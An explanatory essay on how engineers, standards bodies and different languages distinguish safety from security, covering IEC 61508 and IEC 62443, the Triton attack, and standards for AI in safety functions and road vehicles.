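# Safety and security: how blurring the two concepts shapes AI requirements and standards

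## What do "safety" and "security" mean, and how are they told apart?

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection from harm that a system may cause, usually by accident, such as when a brake fails, a reactor overheats or a drug pump delivers the wrong dose. "Security" means protection against people who attack or misuse a system on purpose, such as burglars, saboteurs and hackers. Each field has its own standards and training, and often its own regulator.

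Civilian industry took up security later than safety. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, recall that until the end of the Cold War the word "security" was mostly associated with states and their armed forces, while energy, chemical and transport companies developed their safety practices from past accidents. Until 11 September 2001, deliberate attacks were a small part of what those companies and their regulators managed. Since then, safety and security specialists have shared the same plants, airports and networks, but they still train separately and work with different technology.

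Artificial intelligence has brought the terms "safety" and "security" into the same laws and contracts. Dangerous advice from a chatbot looks like a safety problem if the chatbot gives it unprompted and a security problem if a user tricked the chatbot into giving it, even though the text may be identical. Which term applies can determine what a developer has to test and whom it has to tell when something goes wrong. Specialists do not all distinguish the two in the same way.

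### Intent and direction

The more familiar test is whether anyone intended the harm. If someone did, it is a matter of security; if not, it is a matter of safety. The conference abstract *Safety and Security* points out that security therefore presupposes an aggressor, whose behaviour depends on personal factors and on the physical surroundings. Unlike a worn bearing, an aggressor such as a burglar looks for weaknesses, such as an unlocked window.

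Accidents often result from deliberate actions. An operator who switches off an annoying alarm, for example, does so on purpose but means no harm. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, therefore proposes asking whether somebody intended the outcome, rather than the action. Karanikas also cites the engineering company ABB, however, which counts unwanted entry into a system, or interference with its operation, as a security problem whatever the motive.

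The other test is the direction of the harm. In Bieder and Pettersen Gould's wording, safety is the ability of a system not to harm its environment, and security is the ability of the environment not to harm the system. "Environment" here means everything outside the system, including people. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, has an official definition along these lines. Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units in question.

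Most of the time the tests agree. Crossing them gives four boxes, and in two of the boxes they do not.

| | Nobody meant the harm | Somebody meant the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system harms its surroundings** | A valve sticks and a chemical plant leaks gas into a town. Both tests: safety. | An intruder takes over the controls of a sewage works and empties it into a river. Intent: security. Direction: safety. |
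| **The surroundings harm the system** | A tsunami floods a nuclear power station. Intent: safety. Direction: security. | A thief copies customer records from a company's servers. Both tests: security. |

The direction test seems least natural when applied to the tsunami, since few people would call a sea wall a security measure. The sewage works is harder to classify because the harm crosses the boundary twice, from the intruder into the control system and then from the works into the river, and the test gives a different result for each crossing. Harm also crosses twice in any attack that uses a machine to hurt people outside it, and in some accidents. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the sea damaged the plant, which then contaminated the land around it.

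### The SEMA framework

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) started from this disagreement in *The SEMA referential framework*. They were writing for people who protect critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to work on one system and may use the two words differently. They argued that a misunderstanding at the design stage wastes time and money, and can leave a risk that each team believes the other is handling.

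Their framework, SEMA (System–Environment, Malicious–Accidental), uses both tests as axes. The intent axis has two values, malicious and accidental. The direction axis has three: from the environment to the system, from the system to the environment, and from one part of the system to another, which covers a system that damages itself. Together, the axes form a grid of six boxes.

Users of the grid mark the boxes that one industry's definition of "safety" or "security" covers, then compare the result with another industry's. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet did this for power grids, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found that the definitions overlapped in some places and contradicted each other in others. The aim was to reveal hidden differences, so that a power grid engineer and a nuclear engineer can see that they have been using the same word for different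 things, without either having to give it up.

A later version of the grid shows that the two terms are unclear unless they are defined. *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling* (Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès, 2015), a set of workshop slides, uses "security" for malicious acts that come from outside and "safety" for accidents that spread outward from the system. The boxes where the axes point to different terms seem to contain only question marks. The slides then define what each term covers for that talk. *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (Kriaa, 2016), a thesis, also sets its own definitions. It ties safety to accidental origins and security to malicious ones, sets physical attacks aside, and adds in a footnote that these are working definitions and not absolute.

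Karanikas objects to the System–Environment axis because malicious people can already be inside the system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, and accidents can begin outside it, as at Fukushima. Both examples are strong objections to sorting events into safety and security by direction alone. They are weaker objections to the full grid, which has a box for malice within the system and another for accidents that arrive from outside. But the grid does not define where the system ends. Someone has to decide whether a bodyguard, a maintenance contractor or a pilot is part of the system before filling in any box, and two analysts who decide differently will put the same event in different boxes.

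### What the official definitions cover

Standards bodies have tried to settle what the terms mean by defining them. The usual reference for safety is *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC wrote for the committees that draft standards. It still serves that purpose, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines reduce risk together.

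Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". In the guide, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

Under this wording, safety is a matter of degree, and the acceptable degree can change as society's values or the available technology change. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may otherwise take the label as a promise that there is no risk.

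The definition also doesn't mention intent. It covers harm from any cause, so on a literal reading a factory that a saboteur could easily blow up is not safe. The rest of the guide, however, is written with accidents in mind. It tells drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but by this it means predictable behaviour that the supplier did not intend, including that of children and elderly people. (Writers on AI mostly use "misuse" to mean deliberate harm.) Oddly, neither the guide's definition nor the Electropedia one uses the intent test, which most people would try first. The Electropedia definition uses the direction test, but the guide's doesn't use that either.

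Security has a definition of another type, a list of properties to preserve. Kriaa sets them out in the form that computer engineers use:

- Confidentiality: nobody obtains information without authorisation.
- Integrity: nobody alters the system or its data improperly.
- Availability: the system is ready to deliver its service when needed.

The order of priority among security goals depends on the system. In an office network, confidentiality comes first. In a power plant's control system, availability comes first and confidentiality last, because the plant needs constant access to its data to keep running.

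Of confidentiality, integrity and availability, only confidentiality belongs to security alone. Engineers who study failures have long worked on the other two, since a faulty disk can corrupt a file or stop a service as thoroughly as an intruder can. The word "unauthorised" turns the list into a definition of security, and it reintroduces the intent test, or something close to it.

The vocabularies of safety and security have a similar structure. Schnieder, Schnieder and Ständer, in *Railway Safety and Security*, drew Guide 51's chain from hazard to harm as a diagram of causes and events, did the same for a set of security terms then under discussion at ISO, and found that the diagrams had the same structure. Nancy Leveson, who contributed a chapter to Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, goes further and calls safety and security two sides of one coin. The two are less alike when someone tries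 to quantify them. Engineers can estimate a component's failure rate from experience, but the chance of an attack depends on who knows about a weakness and what they want, which Ladkin argues in *The Notion of Security Risk* is not something an engineer can estimate. Engineering standards therefore tend to grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail and security by how capable an attacker the system must withstand.

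### Doors

The definitions of safety and security matter partly because a measure that serves one aim may not serve the other. The standard example is a door. Kriaa describes an exit from a building with restricted access, which a designer thinking about fire wants unlocked so that people can get out, while a designer thinking about intruders wants it locked.

The conflict is sharpest when the power fails, because an electric lock must then either lock or unlock the door. In one design, which locksmiths call "fail-safe", an electromagnet holds the door shut, so the door unlocks when the current stops. In another, called "fail-secure", a spring holds the bolt in place and current is needed to withdraw it, so the door stays locked. The fail-safe lock lets people escape a fire, but a burglar can get in by cutting the electricity. The fail-secure lock prevents this but may trap staff inside during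 a fire.

An ordinary door can avoid this problem with a push bar on the inside that works without power, while the lock still keeps people on the street out. This works because the people who need to leave and the people who must not enter are on opposite sides of the door. *Two sides of the same coin*, an article on how safety and security interact in practice, treats the clash between enabling and restricting movement as one of three underlying paradoxes, which suggests that such solutions are not always available.

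A safety feature can also be a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Kriaa retells the story of a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its designers wanted the doors to unlock if the car rolled over in a crash, which they detected by the weight pressing on the roof. The feature worked as intended, but thieves found that they could unlock the doors by jumping on the roof.

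The cockpit door is the case with the gravest consequences. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors that the crew can lock from the inside, to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had stepped out, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as designed. Its designers had assumed that the danger would be in the cabin, so they let the person at the controls refuse entry.

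The crash is hard to classify. It is a security event by the intent test, and Karanikas finds it strange that the authorities investigated it as a safety event. Their choice is less strange by the direction test, since no outsider attacked the aircraft. In SEMA's terms, the door protected against malice from the environment, but here the malice came from within the system, if the pilots count as part of it.

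### Everyday English

Some readers of laws and policy documents never open Guide 51, so ordinary usage matters too. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied it in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* by building what they call a behavioral profile for each of six words: "safe", "secure", "risky" and their matching nouns. They coded the grammatical and lexical contexts in which people use each word, then compared the patterns across the words.

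Everyday use only partly matched the distinctions specialists make. "Safety", "security", "safe" and "secure" were each widely used in several senses, and the study concluded that a single definition would be extremely difficult to write. Most technical definitions treat risk as a quantity, but ordinary speakers rarely do.

Boholm and colleagues found that people frequently use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative, as in "safer" or "more secure", which is evidence against reading the words as all-or-nothing. This is hard to square with Guide 51, which says the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. Ordinary speakers may be closer to engineers' understanding of "safe" than engineers suppose. They differ more from engineers on the distinction between safety and security, even though English has a separate word for each.

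### Three kinds of blurring

Complaints that policy "confuses safety with security" can refer to the blurring of words, of requirements or of institutions, and it helps to keep these separate.

Blurring of words occurs when one word means both safety and security. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* each cover both, so readers must infer the intended meaning from context. This can also happen in English when a writer uses "safety" to include protection against hackers or "security" to include protection against faulty products.

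Blurring of requirements occurs when people assume that one requirement serves both safety and security, which is sometimes true. Machines that exchange messages often attach a short checksum, which shows whether interference on the line has garbled the data. A message authentication code does a similar job with a secret key, so it catches both random errors and deliberate changes, and Kriaa reports that it can replace the checksum. A checksum can't replace the code, because an attacker who changes the message can simply compute a new checksum. Similarly, a backup that is an exact copy doesn't help much against an attacker, because it has the same vulnerabilities as the original. Kriaa warns that people too often assume that a safety assessment will "naturally" pick up the security risks, or the other way round. That assumption makes the blurring harmful, because a system can then pass a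 real test and still have a gap that nobody examined.

Institutional blurring occurs when one body becomes responsible for both safety and security. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the French civil aviation authority have both had security added to their duties, with very little research to guide them on how to combine the two. Safety work depends on sharing data about failures as openly as possible, but security work may require keeping the same data secret. A joint authority has to resolve that conflict internally, whereas two separate authorities would have to negotiate with each other.

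None of the three kinds requires the others. For example, a German regulator can keep separate rulebooks and teams of inspectors for safety and security, even though *Sicherheit* means both. An English-speaking government can make one office responsible for both and accept a single test for them, despite having two words.

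## How do engineering standards divide the two, and what happens where they meet?

Engineering standards mostly keep safety and security apart. For industrial control systems, the IEC 61508 safety series covers failures of control and protection equipment, and the IEC 62443 security series covers people breaking into such equipment. A chemical company may have to apply both to the same controller, often with different teams and outside assessors. Neither series has a formula for converting its grades into the other's.

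### IEC 61508: how rarely may it fail?

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) describes IEC 61508 as arguably the most widely adopted safety standard, with adaptations for healthcare, railways, cars, aerospace and nuclear power. The standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, it covers an electronic sensor that opens a boiler's valve when the pressure gets too high, but not the boiler's thick steel wall, which protects people without any such system.

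Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong with the machine or plant and how badly it could hurt someone. Where a hazard calls for it, they specify a safety function, an action that brings the equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. They then work out how often that function may fail dangerously, which sets its safety integrity level, or SIL. They choose, build and test the equipment only after that. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 sent to national committees for a vote, extends the same duties through maintenance and later modifications until the plant closes.

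For a safety function that works continuously, the levels are these:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

IEC does not prescribe a SIL for any particular hazard. Engineers derive it from the risk they consider tolerable. Take an invented example, a factory robot that runs day and night beside its human colleagues. The hazard is that the arm hits someone at full speed, and the safety function is a limiter that keeps the arm slow. The company decides that it can tolerate one death per robot in 100,000 years. Somebody stands within reach a fifth of the time, and a quarter of full-speed blows would kill. One dangerous failure in twenty would therefore cause a death, and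 the sum runs:

- 0.00001 deaths per year ÷ (1/5 × 1/4) = 0.0002 dangerous failures per year
- 0.0002 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour

That falls in the range for SIL 3. It amounts to one dangerous failure in 5,000 years, so with 5,000 such robots at work, the maker should expect about one a year.

Other safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, may go unused for years. For these, IEC sets the probability of failure each time the function has to act. A SIL 3 shutdown may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. For a single system, a manufacturer can claim a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 10⁻⁵ per demand, which the drafters consider the best that relatively complex equipment can currently achieve.

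Records of past failures support these rates for relays and chips, which wear out at random, but not for software, which doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC calls such failures systematic, and the draft states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". Developers instead follow the design and testing methods that the standard prescribes for the chosen SIL, and may then treat the target rate as met. A software SIL therefore indicates how carefully the software was developed, and its failure rate is assigned by convention.

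### IEC 62443: which attacker must it stop?

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) describes IEC 62443 as adding IT security to the topics IEC 61508 covers. The IEC 62443 documents fall into four groups: general concepts, security management, whole systems and components. Braband found the two series "only loosely linked" at the time.

IEC 62443 has levels too, but it defines them by the attacker:

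| Security level | Whom the system must withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaches it casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial control systems |
| 4 | An attacker with the same specialist skills and sophisticated means, but extensive resources and high motivation |

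Engineers divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and set a target level for each zone, which determines the measures they have to install. At level 1, the system has to identify the people who use it. At level 3, anyone who logs in over an untrusted network needs a second proof of identity besides a password, and at level 4 this applies on every network.

Level 1 of IEC 62443 does not fit the intent test, since a technician who plugs the wrong laptop into the wrong socket means no harm. The standard still treats the breach as a security matter, much as ABB does with any unwanted entry.

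The table gives no failure rate because, as Ladkin argued, engineers cannot estimate the chance of an attack. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) lists the attackers' skills and means among the factors that determine this chance. The designer controls few of these factors, and they can change overnight. Suppose the 5,000 robots share a flaw in their remote-access software. Random faults would disable about one speed limiter a year. An intruder who found the flaw might disable all 5,000 in an afternoon, but there may never be such an intruder.

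A programming mistake is also present in every robot, yet IEC 61508 still lets the maker claim a failure rate. This weakens the contrast with security somewhat, because it shows that the number on the safety side is partly a convention. But a programming mistake causes a failure only when the conditions that trigger it occur, whereas an attacker looks for those conditions and creates them. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore some evidence that the mistake rarely causes failures in practice, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who has not yet tried.

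The aviation industry has tried to use probabilities anyway. Blanquart and colleagues examined ED-202, a security specification for aircraft from the European standards body EUROCAE, which sorts attacks into five bands of likelihood from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". The bands resemble the probability ranges that aircraft engineers use for accidents. The security level of a protective measure, from E up to A, depends on how many bands it lowers the attack's likelihood.

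As a result, a measure against a worse outcome can get a lower grade. If an attack would be catastrophic but is already extremely remote, a measure that makes it one band less likely gets level D, the second lowest. A measure that makes a less damaging but frequent attack three bands less likely gets level B. In aviation safety, the severity of the outcome sets the grade, so the measure against the catastrophe would start at the highest level.

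Blanquart and colleagues resolve this by splitting the security level into conformity, the confidence that a measure works as its designers intended, and effectiveness, how well it stops an attack when it does work. They propose deriving conformity from the safety grade, because a more critical system deserves more careful engineering whatever the threat. Effectiveness needs its own analysis of likely attackers. For example, a highly critical system that hardly anyone can reach may need only a simple lock, but its owner should be very sure that the lock works. This split saves work because the careful development that IEC 61508 requires can count towards both safety and security, and only the study of attackers has to start afresh.

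### Cars and company networks

Carmakers divide the subject three ways. Consider a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian:

- A memory chip has failed. This is a matter for ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars.
- Every part works, but the camera software doesn't recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. This belongs to ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".
- Someone has sent false messages over the car's internal network. This comes under ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity.

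ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. The target for grade D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour from random hardware faults. ISO 21448 came later, because driver-assistance systems can cause accidents without any part breaking. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but not cyberattacks.

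Under ISO/SAE 21434, which has no equivalent failure rate, engineers can rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it would take. They also rate the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy, using the severity classes of ISO 26262 for safety. The car standards therefore share a scale for the severity of an outcome but not for its likelihood.

The standards also leave some work for safety and security engineers to negotiate. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a white paper on automating the analysis, notes that safety and security measures may conflict, reinforce each other or have no effect on each other. Software can help find the conflicts, but in the paper's scheme, engineers from both sides still decide what to do about them.

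The voluntary Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies to organisations instead of products. NIST first published it in 2014 and released version 2.0 in February 2024. The framework groups cybersecurity work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", describe how thoroughly an organisation manages its cybersecurity risk. The framework sets no failure rates and covers people's safety mainly as something a cyberattack could endanger, so a chemical company could reach the top tier without testing whether its shutdown valve closes.

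### The Triton attack

In 2017, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly. Investigators found that intruders had reached its safety controllers, the separate computers that stop the process when pressure or temperature leaves the permitted range. The intruders had installed malware that could change how those controllers behaved, which researchers named Triton. The controllers detected a fault during the intrusion and shut the plant down, as designed. Nobody was hurt. Stuxnet had sabotaged industrial equipment years earlier, but Triton was the first publicly known malware built to tamper with safety controllers.

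The attack undermined a calculation that plant safety depends on. If the ordinary control system loses control of the pressure once in ten years, and the emergency shutdown fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, multiplying the two gives one explosion in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Someone who can disable the shutdown and then raise the pressure can cause both failures together, so the plant's real risk depends on what that person wants. The failure rates on the controllers' certificates may still be correct, but they don't account for deliberate attacks.

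After Triton, it was hard to defend a safety analysis that simply assumed nobody would tamper with the safety controllers. But the details of the attack don't show that safety and security need a single standard and a single team. The intruders got in through the company's networks, and someone had left a physical key switch on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. Existing security practice covered both lapses, and IEC 61508 had included malicious action among the things to consider in a hazard analysis since its 2010 edition. Better use of the separate standards might have prevented the attack, and merging them would not have helped if the plant had applied the merged standard badly.

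### The bridging documents

IEC has kept its safety and security series separate and written rules for where they meet. The binding rule is in IEC 61508. Under the 2025 draft of its next edition, the safety team must consider malicious and unauthorised actions during the hazard analysis, for every relevant stage of the system's life. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable attack, the draft calls protective measures "essential" at all the relevant stages. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security instead of specifying the measures itself.

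The safety team must therefore ask whether an attack could create a hazard, and the security team must work out how to stop the attack. According to IEC (2026), the final vote on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue still lists the edition as in development, and *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, a functional-safety industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

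IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, gives the fuller account of how to use the two series together. SIST's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), the Slovenian edition, reproduces its text. The report's introduction gives the growing connection of industrial systems, particularly by wireless, as the reason for concern. As a technical report, IEC TR 63069 offers guidance and imposes no requirements, though a customer could write it into a contract or a regulator could write it into a rule.

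The central idea of IEC TR 63069 is the "security environment", an area in which all relevant security countermeasures "are in place and effective". The security team creates and maintains this environment so that attacks don't reach the safety functions. The safety team can then assess those functions assuming the protection works, but it must not weaken that protection. Each team must also check that its measures are compatible with the other's. Where measures conflict, IEC TR 63069 recommends a trade-off analysis as part of a wider risk assessment.

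Much of the report deals with vocabulary. A table lists terms that the two series define differently, and the report therefore uses words such as "safety", "security" and "risk" carefully. IEC 62443 defines a countermeasure partly as something that reduces a threat by "minimizing the harm it can cause", and the report adds a note that these words "do not relate to functional safety". Even though English has separate words for safety and security, a safety engineer without that note could read the definition as a promise to protect people, when it is about limiting the damage from an attack.

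Ladkin (2019), in a message headed *IEC TR 63069* on a mailing list for safety engineers, rejected the idea that safety and security analyses can be completely separate. Another member had asked whether the drafters assumed that security measures would never harm the safety of the system. Ladkin thought the drafters had ignored this point and would have to confront it. Security measures can harm safety, for instance when a firewall delays a message that triggers an emergency stop.

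Safety measures can also weaken security. *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, a message on the same mailing list, discusses a railway interlocking, the system that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path. Emergency keys and passwords may let staff act quickly in a crisis but also let an intruder in. Engineers who delay software updates to keep the interlocking stable leave it open to attacks on publicly known vulnerabilities.

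The weakest part of this arrangement is its assumption that security measures stay effective. A measure can stop working without any change to the plant, because someone has published a new way around it. The safety assessment then relies on an assumption that is no longer true. The security team wants to fix this by installing an update at once, while the safety team wants to test the changed system first. IEC TR 63069 has sections on preparing for incidents and handling them, but the company has to decide how long the plant may run in the meantime.

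Individual industries have their own documents linking safety and security. For machinery, *Safety of machinery* goes through the main headings of IEC 62443, from identifying users to keeping resources available, and relates them to safety controls. The nuclear industry has IEC 62859, which goes further than guidance. Its full title, as cited in *Cyber LOPA* (2020), includes the phrase "requirements for coordinating safety and cybersecurity".

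The SSAF paper suggests another way to keep the teams separate while preserving the connections between their work. It links individual software requirements in IEC 61508 to requirements in the Common Criteria, a widely used standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The links form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which a change in confidence about one item alters the calculated confidence in others. If the security team became less confident in a login mechanism, the safety team could see which of its own claims this weakened.

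It is hard to say how well this works in practice. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that most research on the relationship between safety and security deals with design and methods of risk analysis, and little of it with how organisations manage the two from day to day.

### Functional safety for AI

AI makes the division still harder to maintain, because nobody writes down in advance exactly what a trained model should do. Training data takes the place of a specification, so a tester can't check the model against one line by line. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, notes that established functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

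The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I contains AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose numbers they understand. Class II needs extra methods on top of the existing standards. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A single product can contain components from several classes. The program library that runs a neural network may belong to class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

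A separate scale describes what the AI does. At usage level A1, it can make decisions within the safety function. At level D, it has no influence on the safety function, because engineers have separated the two. In the robot example, a neural network that watches for people and slows the arm would be at level A1. It would be at level D if it only planned the arm's movements and couldn't affect the conventional limiter that controls the speed. At level D, existing standards suffice for any class of AI, which gives designers a strong reason to keep the AI out of the safety function.

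TR 5469 divides attacks into two groups. The first uses inputs that break the software itself, for example by overflowing the memory set aside for them. TR 5469 leaves these attacks to security standards, including IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27001. The second uses inputs that make the model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. For example, an attacker can calculate changes to an image that are too small for a human to notice, or put specially designed stickers on an object in front of the camera. TR 5469 considers the existing standards for conventional systems insufficient for these attacks and discusses them directly.

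Safety engineers have a reason to study such inputs even where they expect no attacker, because a hardware fault or ordinary sensor noise can also push a model towards a wrong answer. The report describes several defences and notes that researchers have since found cases where some of them fail. It also recommends a supervising function that takes over when it detects a problem. It accepts having no protection in some cases where the only people who could carry out the attack are also the only ones it could hurt.

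But the report covers only how to keep the system safe while a threat exists, and leaves control of the attacker to others. IEC 62443 probably does not fill that gap. Its levels mostly concern access to the system, which a person with a sticker does not need. Its rules on checking inputs cover malformed data and impossible values, but a photograph of an object with a sticker on it contains neither. The report also warns that the properties that help a model resist attack can conflict with those that functional safety needs. It leaves that conflict to a higher-level assessment of the system's suitability, but does not describe how to carry one out.

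ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. They closed an earlier single-document project in May 2024 and split the work into parts. The first part sets requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. BSI, its British counterpart, describes the series as including only "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". Detailed protection against attackers therefore stays with the security standards. The series was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when the comment period closed on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

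The delay to TS 22440 matters for the next edition of IEC 61508, whose draft covers class I software under its ordinary rules and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft provides no route to compliance for class III software, although the SIL of the hardware that runs it can still be assessed. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is complete, it will permit manufacturers to use a class II neural network in a safety function under conditions that exist only in draft.

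For road vehicles, ISO published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), in December 2024. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and covers AI that malfunctions or doesn't perform well enough, with separate chapters on data and AI system design. It doesn't set out to address failures caused by attacks, which remain with ISO/SAE 21434. According to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, work on measuring the safety of AI in vehicles began only in June 2026.

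If dirt covers part of a stop sign and a car fails to stop, the carmaker's safety team has a performance problem to fix under ISO/PAS 8800. If someone has covered the same part with a sticker to fool the car, the security team has an attack to analyse. The camera may produce almost the same picture in both cases, and the same extra training images might help with both. The safety team can estimate from road data how often signs get dirty, but the security team can't use such data to estimate how often someone will design a sticker.

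## What happens in languages that have one word for both?

In German, a carmaker's safety team and security team would both be working on *Sicherheit*. Engineers who need to be clearer add another word, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *IT-Sicherheit* (the security of computers and their data). Speakers of Spanish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese do much the same.

| Language | Shared word | Compounds for safety | Compounds for security |
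|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Sicherheit* | *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety), *Arbeitssicherheit* (safety at work) | *IT-Sicherheit*, *Informationssicherheit* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad funcional*, *seguridad vial* (road safety) | *ciberseguridad*, *seguridad de la información* |
| Swedish | *säkerhet* | *trafiksäkerhet* (road safety), *patientsäkerhet* (patient safety) | *cybersäkerhet*, *informationssäkerhet* |
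| Russian | *bezopasnost* | *pozharnaya bezopasnost* (fire safety) | *kiberbezopasnost*, *informatsionnaya bezopasnost* |
| Chinese | *ānquán* | *gōngnéng ānquán* (functional safety) | *xìnxī ānquán* (information security), *wǎngluò ānquán* (cybersecurity) |

People sometimes misread *Sicherheit* when it isn't part of a compound. *Security Culture*, a post on a German blog about security policy, describes the unathletic guards of "DB Sicherheit" on the German railways. The writer wondered how these men could protect anyone from an aggressive drunk, then noticed a first-aid kit on one guard's belt and remembered that *Sicherheit* can also mean safety.

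Some specialists use a different noun instead of adding words to the shared one. In Spanish shipping, *seguridad marítima* covers wrecks and fires, while *protección marítima* covers piracy and terrorism.

Compounds work well for the things they name, but they leave gaps. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *ānquán* is the same"), describes those in Chinese. Functional safety has a settled name, but it is only one part of safety, and safety in general has no clear term. *Xìtǒng ānquán* ("system safety") could equally mean the security of a system, and *ānquán* alone means both safety and security. Security has a similar gap, because information security and cybersecurity together leave out guards at a gate and sabotage by a supplier.

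Having one word for both causes the most trouble in sentences that need both ideas. Safety engineers who want colleagues to take hackers seriously use the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". In Chinese, translating both "secure" and "safe" as *ānquán* makes the slogan a tautology.

### French has two words, and they trade places

French has the nouns *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but industries use them differently. Foncsi, the French foundation behind Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, uses *sécurité* for the risks inherent in hazardous industries and *sûreté* for external threats, and notes that people often confuse the two.

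Air transport follows this convention. *Sécurité* means preventing crashes, and *agents de sûreté* search passengers' bags. In nuclear power, however, *sûreté* means preventing reactor accidents. In French law, *sécurité nucléaire* is the broader term, covering *sûreté*, radiation protection and measures against malicious acts.

Neither industry has much trouble with this, since everyone in it uses the same convention. The difficulty comes with subjects common to both, such as AI. A general text on AI can't rely on either convention and has to define the words again.

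### What linguists have found

*Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (Goddard, Junker and Ye, 2024) compares the English, German and Chinese words in its title. A dictionary would explain *Sicherheit* as "safety" or "security", which brings the English distinction into the German word. To avoid this, the paper uses the natural semantic metalanguage, a method in which linguists paraphrase each word using only very simple words that they believe every language can translate, then compare the paraphrases. A rough, invented paraphrase of "safe" might be "bad things will not happen to people here". The paper also draws on large collections of real texts.

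Paraphrases of what the words mean in use indicate that the concepts differ between languages more than many people would expect, and that the differences are related to culture. The paraphrases distinguish two senses of *ānquán*, and more than one concept behind the English word "security", some of them involving countries. So a single word can carry two meanings that its speakers use differently. But the paraphrases describe usage, so they can't show whether someone who drafts a regulation in Chinese thinks about it differently from someone who drafts one in English.

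Makarova, Nesset and Janda (2025), in *Security in Slavic*, took a more statistical approach to eleven related languages. They took the first 100 examples each of "security" and "safety" from InterCorp, a collection of texts with their translations. For each example, they recorded which root (the core of a word, without prefixes or endings) the translator had used. They had enough data for Belarusian only for "safety".

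In Ukrainian, Slovene and Croatian, the translators used a single root for all 200 examples. Russian came close, with the root of *bezopasnost* in 95 translations of "security" and 89 of "safety". In Bulgarian, the root of *sigurnost* appeared in 80 translations of "security", and the root of *bezopasnost* in 90 of "safety". Bulgarian therefore divides the two concepts much as English does, although its close relative Croatian does not.

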